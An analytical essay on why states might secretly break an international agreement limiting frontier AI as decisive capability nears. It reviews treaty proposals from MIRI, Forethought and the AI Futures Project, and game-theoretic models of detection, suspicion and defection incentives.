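# Secret defection from a negotiated AI monopoly as decisive capability approaches

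## Negotiated AI monopolies and breakout

A negotiated AI monopoly is an agreement that only a joint body, or developers working within jointly set limits, may build the most advanced ("frontier") AI. Its advocates want to prevent a race in which each state hurries and skimps on safety for fear that another will build it first. States that joined would have to trust, or check, that nobody was still racing in secret. That could get harder as AI improves, because a member might gain more by cheating, up to the point where one with a secret lead could impose its will on all the others.

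No state has ever joined a negotiated AI monopoly, so any account of how one would break down has to rely on formal models, draft treaties, estimates of what a state could hide, and comparisons with similar older agreements, mainly cartels and arms treaties.

### Decisive advantage and takeoff

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *Decisive capability* is the level of AI capability that would give a sole holder that advantage. If two rivals had the same system at once, the balance between them might stay roughly the same. Nobody knows what that level is, and reaching it need not involve a superweapon. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes how faster economic growth could lead to dominance. If AI made the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year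 and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years, assuming they started level.

The usual reason for expecting leads of that size is the *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI and progress accelerates. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, each improvement also makes it better at producing the next one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns that this loop might lead to AI far above human ability within months or a few years. The report is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The end point of the loop is *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes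 from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Rivals have years to copy, steal or catch up in a slow takeoff, but may have only weeks in a fast one.

A six-month lead matters more when progress is faster. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have cut the *compute* (computing power) needed to train a system of a given ability threefold each year. At that pace, a developer six months ahead can match its rival's system with a little under 60 per cent of the rival's compute, which is a real advantage but one the rival can cancel by buying more chips. In a scenario from Forethought's working note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), algorithmic efficiency rises by five orders of magnitude within a year. If the gain comes evenly, efficiency rises in six months by a factor of 10^2.5, or about 316, which would take a little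 over five years at the threefold pace.

In this example, a six-month lead amounts to five yearly generations of models. Scher and colleagues describe how, in a recent five-year period, the field went from programs that could not hold a conversation to models that solve hard exam questions. Bigger computers also contributed a great deal to that progress, so the comparison overstates what better algorithms achieved alone. The five orders of magnitude are a possibility that Forethought wants political leaders to take seriously, not a forecast, and the note's author thinks a milder future is more likely. But the example shows why a lead that would matter little in most industries might be decisive in AI.

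### Three proposals

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is the strictest of the current proposals. In it, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations used in training) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models of 2025, used roughly four and five times the proposed limit. Owners would have to move chip clusters into monitored facilities if they exceed 16 H100-equivalents (H100e, after a common AI chip), which cost about half a million dollars in 2025. The draft also bans research into better training methods, because a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would otherwise let smaller and smaller clusters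 do forbidden work. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, decides by consensus. Nobody builds frontier AI under these terms, but the arrangement can still be called a monopoly because the council would have the final say on raising the limit, and one of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored development project.

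In January 2026, Forethought proposed a monopoly in the literal sense, with a single producer. A coalition of states would found an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the intergovernmental consortium that once ran the world's communications satellites. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.) The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. China could join later, but not as a founder. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the AI, and members would promise not to train any model above 10^27 FLOP outside the project without its approval, a limit a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough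 to win any ordinary vote alone, but the most important decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Forethought wants the monopoly, even a short one, mainly because a project with no close competitor could pause for some months in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

The most detailed of the three is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The project's *AI 2040* is a story in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The project recommends this course but puts the chance of anything like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent. Under the deal, both states declare their AI chips and let each other inspect their data centres, and companies publish how they train their models. In Astral Codex Ten's description,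 firms such as Anthropic and Alibaba continue to train and sell models in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts while researchers work out how to make smarter systems safe. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's newer data centres, a provision known as mutually assured compute destruction.

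Plan A is meant to let more companies and countries reach the frontier of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote it with five others, called a monopoly or oligopoly on AI terrible in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan would not create a global regulator either, since each state would police its own firms. The two governments would jointly hold a monopoly only on deciding how far anyone may advance AI. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, similarly describes the plan as fundamentally an arms control deal. Cheating poses a similar problem under this arrangement as under a joint project, because a state that secretly trains a model above the shared limit gains the same kind of lead as one that secretly competes with a joint project.

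No state has yet agreed to limits on AI, and diplomacy is a long way from a negotiated AI monopoly. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement on keeping humans in control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

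### Ways to break an agreement

*Breakout* is a member's attempt to reach decisive capability outside the agreement before the others can respond. How long it takes depends largely on the *overhang*, meaning compute or known algorithms that the agreement keeps out of AI research but that a member could quickly use for it if the agreement failed. In an example Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours, the leading developers are one year away from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029. By 2033 the world has far more chips, and if the deal then fails, the remaining progress might take them a month. Scher and colleagues face the same problem because their draft leaves existing chips in use. They think that if the coalition scrapped the chips and the factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for breakout. They accept a shorter warning time so that people can keep the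 AI services they already use, and rely on inspection to make up for it.

A member can break out openly by withdrawing. Like most arms treaties, MIRI's draft allows withdrawal, but it requires twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those months, the departing state must ship its large chip clusters and chip-making machines to places the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still face what the draft calls protective actions, which range from sanctions to sabotage to military strikes. A state determined to leave probably would not honour these terms. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions, although everyone knew it had left.

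Where members build AI together, the state that hosts the machines can take them. Half of the compute in Forethought's project would be in the United States, and the note considers whether the US might take full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. To guard against this, it proposes giving every founding government kill switches. It also proposes encrypting the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI, and sharing them out in parts so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. A host that got past these obstacles would start with the best system in existence, which no hidden laboratory could match. The host might plan the seizure in secret, but it would struggle to hide the seizure itself.

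*Secret defection* means breaking the agreement while appearing to keep it. It usually takes the form of a *covert project*, a hidden AI development effort that violates the agreement. The project might be hidden at an undeclared site full of smuggled chips, or in a declared data centre that is subject to inspection. Kokotajlo worries about work that passes for harmless safety research but is in fact training a more powerful model. Estimates vary of how much a state could conceal and for how long.

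Secret defection is the main subject here because every response to cheating depends on detecting it. Sanctions, strikes and kill switches are of no use against a project that nobody has found. After a withdrawal or seizure, the other members at least know that the agreement is over, even if they learn late. Suspicion can also do harm when no covert project exists, because a state that has kept every promise may have no way to prove it. A government that suspects a covert project has to weigh, as Scher and colleagues put it, the risk that the project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence itself.

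Better algorithms would make secret defection easier. In the online discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research and to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another asked what would happen once somebody in those laboratories found a way to run superintelligence on very little hardware. Both governments would know the method, and each could use it without the other's knowledge. The only safeguard the questioner could suggest was a fear of the technology so strong that each government would refuse to use it even while believing that the other might. That is possible, but it would take much more conviction than signing the deal.

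### The argument in outline

Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong gave an early version of the argument that the temptation to defect grows as decisive capability approaches. It rests on five premises:

1. Some level of AI capability would give a sole holder a decisive strategic advantage, and the members of the agreement believe this.
2. The closer the permitted frontier comes to that level, the less time and compute a defector needs to cover the remaining distance, and the better its chance of arriving before the others detect it and respond.
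3. A defector that arrives first escapes punishment. Sanctions and retaliation deter a state that has to go on living among its equals, and the holder of a decisive advantage would have no equals.
4. The benefits of keeping the agreement, chiefly safety and a share in the common gains, do not grow fast enough over the same period to make up for the growing reward of defection.
5. No member can be certain that the others are not running covert projects, and each knows that the others face the same choice, so the fear of coming second adds to the hope of coming first.

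If all five hold, a member's expected gain from secret defection rises as AI nears decisive capability, so an agreement that every member was content to keep in its early years could fail shortly before AI reaches that point.

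## When keeping the agreement pays

Whether the argument works depends on how much a state would gain by cheating compared with what it would give up. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, express this comparison as a short formula. Their paper is about AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to other states what a chip had computed or block forbidden work, but the model in its appendix fits almost any agreement between two powers to limit AI.

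### A two-player model

Two powers already have an agreement. Each can keep it or secretly break it, for example by training a forbidden model. Once one power discovers that the other has cheated, it drops the limits too, and they race. The model needs four values:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power. The balance between them stays roughly as it is, and they avoid the worst risks together.
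- V is the value of winning a race, relative to keeping the agreement. A V of 2 means that a state values dominance twice as highly.
- p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an AI that nobody can control. Both powers then get 0.
- w is the chance that the first defector wins if there is no catastrophe. The loser gets 0.

To collect V, the defector has to escape catastrophe, which has probability 1 − p, and then win, which has probability w. On average, breaking the agreement is worth V(1 − p)w, so the agreement is stable if

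V(1 − p)w < 1.

The highest w the agreement can withstand is therefore 1/(V(1 − p)). If the other side notices a violation at once, the race starts nearly level and w is close to 0.5. The longer a covert project runs undetected, the higher w becomes.

Aarne and Petrie try V = 1.5 and p = 0.1. Their V is a compromise, since dominance might be worth 2 to 10 times as much as the agreement if states valued territory and resources in proportion to how much they held, but about the same if they cared little for anything beyond their present holdings. For p, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They double that figure because a race with no coordination should be more dangerous than the average future, and because the respondents probably did not count lesser disasters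 such as a war over AI.

With these numbers, V(1 − p) is 1.35, and the limit on w is 1/1.35, or 0.74. A state would need odds of nearly three to one for cheating to be the better choice. Aarne and Petrie think inspections could plausibly catch a violation early enough to make such odds very unlikely.

The result depends heavily on V. At V = 2 the limit drops to 0.56, so a defector needs only slightly better than even odds, and p would have to rise to about a third to bring the limit back to 0.75. At V = 3 an even race is worth 1.35, more than the agreement, so even instant detection would not deter anybody. Nobody has measured V for a real government. The limit of 0.74 applies to governments that are fairly content with what they have. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals for its own sake would have a much higher V.

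A state makes the same comparison when deciding whether to sign. A leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning a race would refuse, because its expected payoff from racing is 1.35 × 0.8, or 1.08, which is more than the agreement is worth to it. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe at 17 per cent instead of 10, or if the weaker side offered concessions that raised the agreement's worth above 1.08.

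### When danger alone is enough

If a race is dangerous enough, cheating should not benefit even a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie print the condition for this as p > 1/V, but it should be p > 1 − 1/V, because breaking the agreement is worth V(1 − p) in the defector's best case (w = 1), and that must be less than 1.

Both conditions give a threshold of 0.5 at V = 2. At V = 1.5 the printed formula gives 0.67, twice the correct threshold of 0.33. At V = 3 the printed threshold is too low, which is more serious because an agreement would be counted as safe at p = 0.4 even though a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning would expect 1.08 from breaking it. The paper's formula for the limit on w is correct, so the figure of 0.74 is still correct.

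Aarne and Petrie doubt that even the correct version of this result would hold in reality. A state with an overwhelming lead could slow down and use part of that lead to work on safety, which would lower p until cheating was worthwhile again. They think this matters only for very weak agreements, but it matters more where a covert project might get a long head start, because that head start would both raise the chance of winning and lower the chance of catastrophe.

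### If defeat is better than catastrophe

The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic, since a state would presumably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Suppose that losing the race without a catastrophe is worth 0.4. A defector that loses now keeps something, and breaking the agreement is worth

(1 − p)(Vw + 0.4(1 − w)).

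With V = 1.5 and p = 0.1, this comes to 0.99w + 0.36, which is below 1 only if w is below about 0.65. The defector now needs odds of a little under two to one, down from nearly three to one. At V = 2 the limit falls to 0.44. An even race would then be worth 1.08 to each side, so both would rather race openly than keep the agreement.

That calculation leaves the prize unchanged, but whatever the loser keeps may reduce what the winner gets. If V fell from 1.5 to 1.3 at the same time, the limit on w would rise to 0.79, higher than in the original example. A milder defeat makes cheating less risky, but it weakens the agreement only if victory stays almost as valuable.

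### How much suspicion an agreement can survive

Up to this point each state has known that its rival is honest. The following extension drops that assumption and is not part of Aarne and Petrie's paper. Let r be the probability, in one state's judgement, that the other is already cheating. Suppose that two cheats race on equal terms, and write A for V(1 − p). If losing is again worth 0, the state's expected payoffs are:

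| | Rival keeps the agreement | Rival is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | A(1 − w) |
| Break | Aw | A/2 |

Weighting the columns by 1 − r and r, breaking is the better bet when

(1 − r)Aw + rA/2 > (1 − r) + rA(1 − w).

As long as A is below 2, so that the agreement is better than an even race, this simplifies to

r > (1 − Aw)/(1 − A/2).

With A = 1.35, the threshold falls quickly as w rises:

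| Chance that the first defector wins (w) | Suspicion above which breaking pays (r) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 58% |
| 0.65 | 38% |
| 0.70 | 17% |
| 0.73 | 4.5% |

At w = 0.73 the agreement is still stable by Aarne and Petrie's test, but a government would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of its rival's honesty to keep it. Each percentage-point rise in w lowers the threshold, the highest probability of cheating at which a government would still keep the agreement, by about four points. If defeat is worth 0.4, the threshold at w = 0.60 falls from 58 to 32 per cent.

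A single discovery could push r over the threshold. Aarne and Petrie point out that finding one secret data centre would make the other side wonder how many more there are. Suspicion can also reinforce itself, because a state that believes its rival is close to the rival's own threshold has a reason to expect cheating. The calculation allows a worried government only two choices, but a real government could demand an inspection or make an accusation before starting a covert project. The thresholds would be higher if those steps usually settled the matter.

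### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Two standard games illustrate the difference between an agreement that fails through temptation and one that fails through mistrust. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other can be relied on to help, and the hare otherwise.

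Trust does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a suspect who was certain of the other's silence would still talk. Mutual betrayal is the only stable outcome. A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and which one the hunters reach depends on what each expects of the other. In Aarne and Petrie's example, two powers are in a stag hunt when w is below 0.74 and in a prisoner's dilemma when it is above. Whether w would cross 0.74 as AI advanced is a separate question.

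In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept advocates' assumptions that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first, but argue that these assumptions also make an American race to build it very dangerous.

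If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, rivals who expected a state to build it would have good reason to attack that state's data centres before the project finished. The state could avoid an attack if its rivals did not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is nearly impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

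A decisive advantage also requires a sudden leap in ability, because rivals would match or interrupt gradual progress. Methods for controlling AI are most likely to fail during such a leap, when researchers have the least time to replace them. Even if a state kept control of its system, its constitutional government might not survive, since the few people in charge of the system could overpower every other institution in the country. In the notation above, war and loss of control raise p, while the risk of a domestic takeover lowers V, because a democracy gains little from winning if it stops being a democracy.

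Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with a payoff table in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (This requires reading the column player's payoff first in the cells where only one state races. In the usual order, restraint would be the best choice even against a racer, and there would be no dilemma.) With these payoffs, a state should keep the agreement if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is keeping it too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

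Dividing Katzke and Futerman's payoffs by 10 gives exactly the extended model above with A = 0.2 and w = 1. If V is 1.5, a race would have to end in catastrophe about 87 per cent of the time to produce that A. The payoffs are only illustrative, and Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if states prefer restraint only mildly. A mild preference for restraint over racing alone does still give a stag hunt, but states can then tolerate less suspicion. At A = 1.35 and w = 0.70, a state needs to be 83 per cent sure of its rival, compared with 11 per cent at Katzke and Futerman's payoffs. The quality of verification needed therefore depends on how dangerous governments believe a race to be, and Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate the chance of losing control.

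One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows that even a little suspicion can lead a state to defect. The United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of the system. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. A state that cared only about survival would go ahead, even if winning brought it nothing but safety from its rival. Katzke and Futerman reply that both states would prefer that neither built it, and that inspections could lower the 20 per cent.

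### Going slightly over the limit

In these games a state either keeps the agreement or abandons it, but a real government could also exceed the limit slightly. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one reader expected neither the United States nor China to attempt a covert project, because any government willing to sign such a deal would be afraid of AI. Another replied that fear would only make the two governments agree on a lower limit, and that each would still gain from exceeding it.

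Suppose two similar governments choose the cap that is best for them jointly. A very small violation by one of them then leaves their combined welfare almost unchanged, or they would have chosen a different cap. Since the violation harms the other government, which now faces a stronger rival and slightly more danger, the violator must have gained, and a lower cap would not remove that temptation.

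The first reader answered that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when it does not suit them. The other agreed but pointed out that this was a different reason from fear of AI. Fear determines the level of the cap, while honour, collusion and transparency determine whether anyone respects it. That distinction is sound, but the argument about small violations assumes that danger rises smoothly with capability. If governments believed that the danger jumped suddenly at some capability level, and set the cap just below it, a violator could lose more than it gained from even a small violation.

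The argument also leaves out how the other side would respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, and they think the results may apply to the United States and China. Each firm profits from its own progress and loses from its rival's. A safety threshold advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the leading firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The paper mainly considers equilibria in which each firm responds to the current situation and not to past behaviour. If the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. At middling risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with the safety threshold. At high risk, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing is not.

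The firms can restrain themselves because each can see what the other is doing. When one pulls ahead, the other races until it has caught up, so a small violation brings only a brief lead. Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay before each firm can see the other's progress. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder restraint is to sustain. The claim that a state can *always* gain by going a little over the limit is therefore too strong for violations that the other side can see and match, but much more plausible for secret ones.

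### RAND's model and the limits of shared fear

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when a race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff F, and the other receives S. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger.

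Against a cautious rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(F − S) to its expected payoff, but accelerating also brings a shared loss of c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which works like the stag hunt. With made-up values of F = 10, S = 4 and x = 0.3, accelerating gains a country 1.2 before subtracting c. The country would still accelerate if c were 1, but would hold back if c were 2 and it trusted its rival to do the same.

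Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game in which AGI may arrive in each round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the ordinary earnings then count for more. Suppose c is 0.5 in the example above, so that accelerating brings a net gain of 0.7, and each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a cautious country needs to earn only about 0.08 more per round than it would by accelerating alone for caution to pay. At 50 per cent, it needs to earn 0.7 more. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of arrival fixed throughout a game and leave a changing chance to future work.

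Fear of catastrophe restrains a state only to the extent that it believes its rival is also holding back. Once the rival is accelerating, both countries will bear the cost c whatever they do, so c has no effect on the choice. Only who comes first still matters, and each prefers to accelerate. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and finds it in a model of a race already under way. The same thing happens in the extended version of Aarne and Petrie's model, where a state facing a cheating rival chooses between A(1 − w) and A/2, and a higher p shrinks both in the same proportion.

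Tan concludes that no catastrophe is large enough to stop such a race, and that greater danger widens the range of conditions in which states deploy AI at an expected loss. This conclusion depends on the danger being the same whether one state races or two. Abraham and colleagues note that two reckless projects might be more dangerous than one, in which case a state that joined the race would add to its own risk even if another state were already racing.

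*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which the chance of catastrophe depends on how careful the winner was. A state that pauses while its rival races still makes the world somewhat safer, because it may win anyway. A racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If two equally capable states get nothing from losing, and small advantages in capability matter a great deal, the paper's formulas imply that both race when they consider catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced.

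Roussel and colleagues also find that unequal states may behave differently. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader then pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its best hope. In Aarne and Petrie's model, by contrast, the leader is reluctant to sign. The models differ because a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model only slows the contest and leaves the leader as the likely winner, whereas Aarne and Petrie's agreement preserves the balance of power while it lasts. A negotiated AI monopoly is closer to Aarne and Petrie's case, since the leading state would have to give up a race it expects to win.

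## Why temptation can grow near decisive capability

Aarne and Petrie's stability condition tests an agreement at one moment. An agreement that meets the condition at signing could fail it later if w, the first defector's chance of winning, rises above the limit, which is 0.74 for V = 1.5 and p = 0.1. Better AI might raise w by shortening the time a covert project has to stay hidden.

### Less time in hiding

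A covert project can build on whatever AI the agreement permits. When members raise the shared limit on AI capability, a member that cheats has less left to develop alone. If inspectors have about the same chance of finding the project each month, a shorter project is more likely to finish undetected.

The following illustration uses invented numbers and comes from none of the published models. Suppose that discovery arrives at a constant rate h = 0.1 a month, or roughly a 10 per cent chance each month, and that the project needs T months to reach decisive capability. It then stays hidden to the end with probability e^(−hT), and a cheat that finishes unseen wins. If the others find the project first, an open race follows and the cheat wins half the time. The chance of winning is therefore

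w = e^(−hT) + 0.5(1 − e^(−hT)) = 0.5 + 0.5e^(−hT).

The last column multiplies w by V(1 − p) = 1.35 to give the value of cheating, where keeping the agreement is worth 1.

| Months needed (T) | Chance of finishing unseen | Chance of winning (w) | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 55% | 0.77 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.95 | 1.29 |

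The chance of winning rises above the 0.74 threshold when about 7.3 months of work remain. A government that would lose on average by starting a two-year project would gain by starting a six-month one, even though the inspectors, the prize and the danger are unchanged.

The 7.3-month figure depends on the invented inputs. The agreement is stable as long as hT stays above about 0.73, so doubling the detection rate shortens the danger period to 3.7 months. If a party caught cheating kept enough of its head start to win 60 per cent of open races instead of half, cheating would be the better choice for the last 10.4 months.

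Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a similar pattern in a fuller model, where states pay for the monitoring that deters cheating. In one version, two equal states pause together, and a breakout succeeds once a secret project has made as much progress as full-speed research would make in a given number of months. If success takes 18 months' worth of progress, the pause can hold for 22.8 months before accumulated chips make breakout too quick. The limit falls to 12.4 months if success takes 12 months' worth of progress, and to 5.7 months if it takes nine. At six, the states cannot sustain a pause, because enough monitoring would cost more than either gains from cooperating. Gan chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the direction of the result is more informative than the exact durations.

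Both calculations assume that as the permitted frontier rises, a cheat needs less further progress to become dominant. That would be true if dominance came from reaching a fixed level of capability, but it may depend on the size of the lead over rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that very advanced AI might let its owner dominate states that had only today's systems, but give no such advantage over states that were just slightly behind. Members of an agreement would all have the permitted AI, so raising the frontier would also make the cheat's rivals more capable, and the lead it needed might not shrink.

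The argument can still hold despite this objection if progress accelerates, because a lead of a few months could then span many technological generations. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead that large was much more likely than a one-generation lead to let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals. On this view, T is the time needed to gain a lead of several generations, and it falls because each generation takes less time. A rising ceiling therefore creates little extra temptation until AI can substantially speed up AI research.

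### A nearer and more certain prize

A covert project costs money and risks exposure from the first day, but brings a benefit only if it succeeds. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) model this trade-off. A leading state shares its less advanced discoveries with a lagging state, which stops its own research in return. In one extension, the lagging state can continue its research in secret. It cannot openly use its discoveries without revealing that it has continued, and an accident during testing would expose it.

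Stafford and Trager find that cheating is worthwhile only under some conditions. When the decisive breakthrough is probably many periods away, the cost of research and the added risk of accidents outweigh the chance of winning. Impatience adds to the effect. At the discount rate in the draft's main example, a prize 20 periods away is worth 36 per cent of its full value, compared with 77 per cent for one five periods away.

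A lead is worth less if it soon disappears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that current cybersecurity cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model, so a rival able to use and improve the stolen model might catch up. Even without theft, rivals have usually caught up with the pioneers of a new technology by imitating them and investing.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), examines when a temporary lead in AGI turns into lasting economic dominance. Its model covers the 20 years after a leader gains a head start of three to 24 months over a follower. Better technology can help the leader deploy more AI, and the resulting experience and income lead to still better technology and more hardware. Imitation and other equalising forces counteract this feedback. The table gives the results for economies in which investment responds quickly to higher productivity.

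| Head start | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start makes extreme dominance more common but hardly changes how often the gap closes. In the middle group, the leader ends up only about 30 per cent richer on average, which is not enough to dictate to anyone. Whether a lead lasts depends mainly on how strongly it reinforces itself. In 96 per cent of the runs that reach a hundredfold gap, a lead in technology directly speeds up its own growth, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

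These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma draws the strength of that feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws are positive, and a positive value is enough to make the gap grow. The high share of diverging runs therefore depends a good deal on the chosen range. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion unlikely would expect many more early leads to fade.

In the stability condition, V depends on how long governments expect a lead to last. If they expected rivals to catch up quickly, V might be 1.1 instead of 1.5. With p still at 0.1, a state certain of winning would then get 0.99 from cheating, slightly less than from keeping the agreement, so no reduction in T would make it cheat.

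### Punishment that comes too late

Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 outline of a paper on AI arms races contains an early statement of the premise that a successful defector escapes punishment. States can punish violations of a nuclear arms agreement afterwards, but a covert intelligence explosion could let the violator "withstand later sanctions". A state that secretly builds its first nuclear weapons still faces countries with far larger arsenals, which can protect their allies.

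The comparison between generally intelligent software and nuclear weapons began with Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). Some writers were calling for regulation to slow the software's development. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman described ways the software differs from nuclear weapons.

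In the illustration above, a discovered cheat still wins half the time. If the response were so effective that a discovered cheat always lost, the chance of winning would be e^(−hT), and the danger period would shrink from 7.3 months to 3.0. Punishment cannot remove those last three months, because a project that finishes undetected is never punished.

Sytsma's simulations suggest that late economic measures would do little against an intelligence explosion. In one set of runs, once the leader is five times as rich as the follower, the follower responds with measures that slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. The strongest version of these measures prevents a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without explosive feedback, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with it.

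A country rich enough to ignore sanctions could still be attacked. Sytsma's explosive runs take about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the follower could have a working nuclear arsenal throughout. Shulman and Armstrong's violator escapes punishment altogether only if it can disarm its rivals. The political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive abilities in more hands. If arsenals remained usable, a country that cheated successfully would still have to fear retaliation.

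Other members might also act before the cheat succeeded. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. China and the United States might hesitate to strike each other's data centres because both have nuclear weapons, and their leaders might dismiss talk of superintelligence as science fiction. But they might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if they could see that an intelligence explosion was under way.

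The threat of punishment therefore stops working only once the violator has succeeded. The other members have the most reason to use force just before that point, so a violator that expects to be discovered may fear punishment most when it is closest to success. Shulman and Armstrong's argument is strongest for a project that stays undetected until it is invulnerable.

### What could hold temptation down

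The members that keep the agreement can use the permitted AI to look for covert projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes a rival's superintelligence as an existential threat to national security, which gives states a strong incentive to monitor one another's progress. In the illustration, the detection rate has to rise in inverse proportion to T, the time a cheat needs. A rate of 0.06 a month is enough when a cheat needs 12 months, but it has to be 0.24 for three months and 0.73 for one month.

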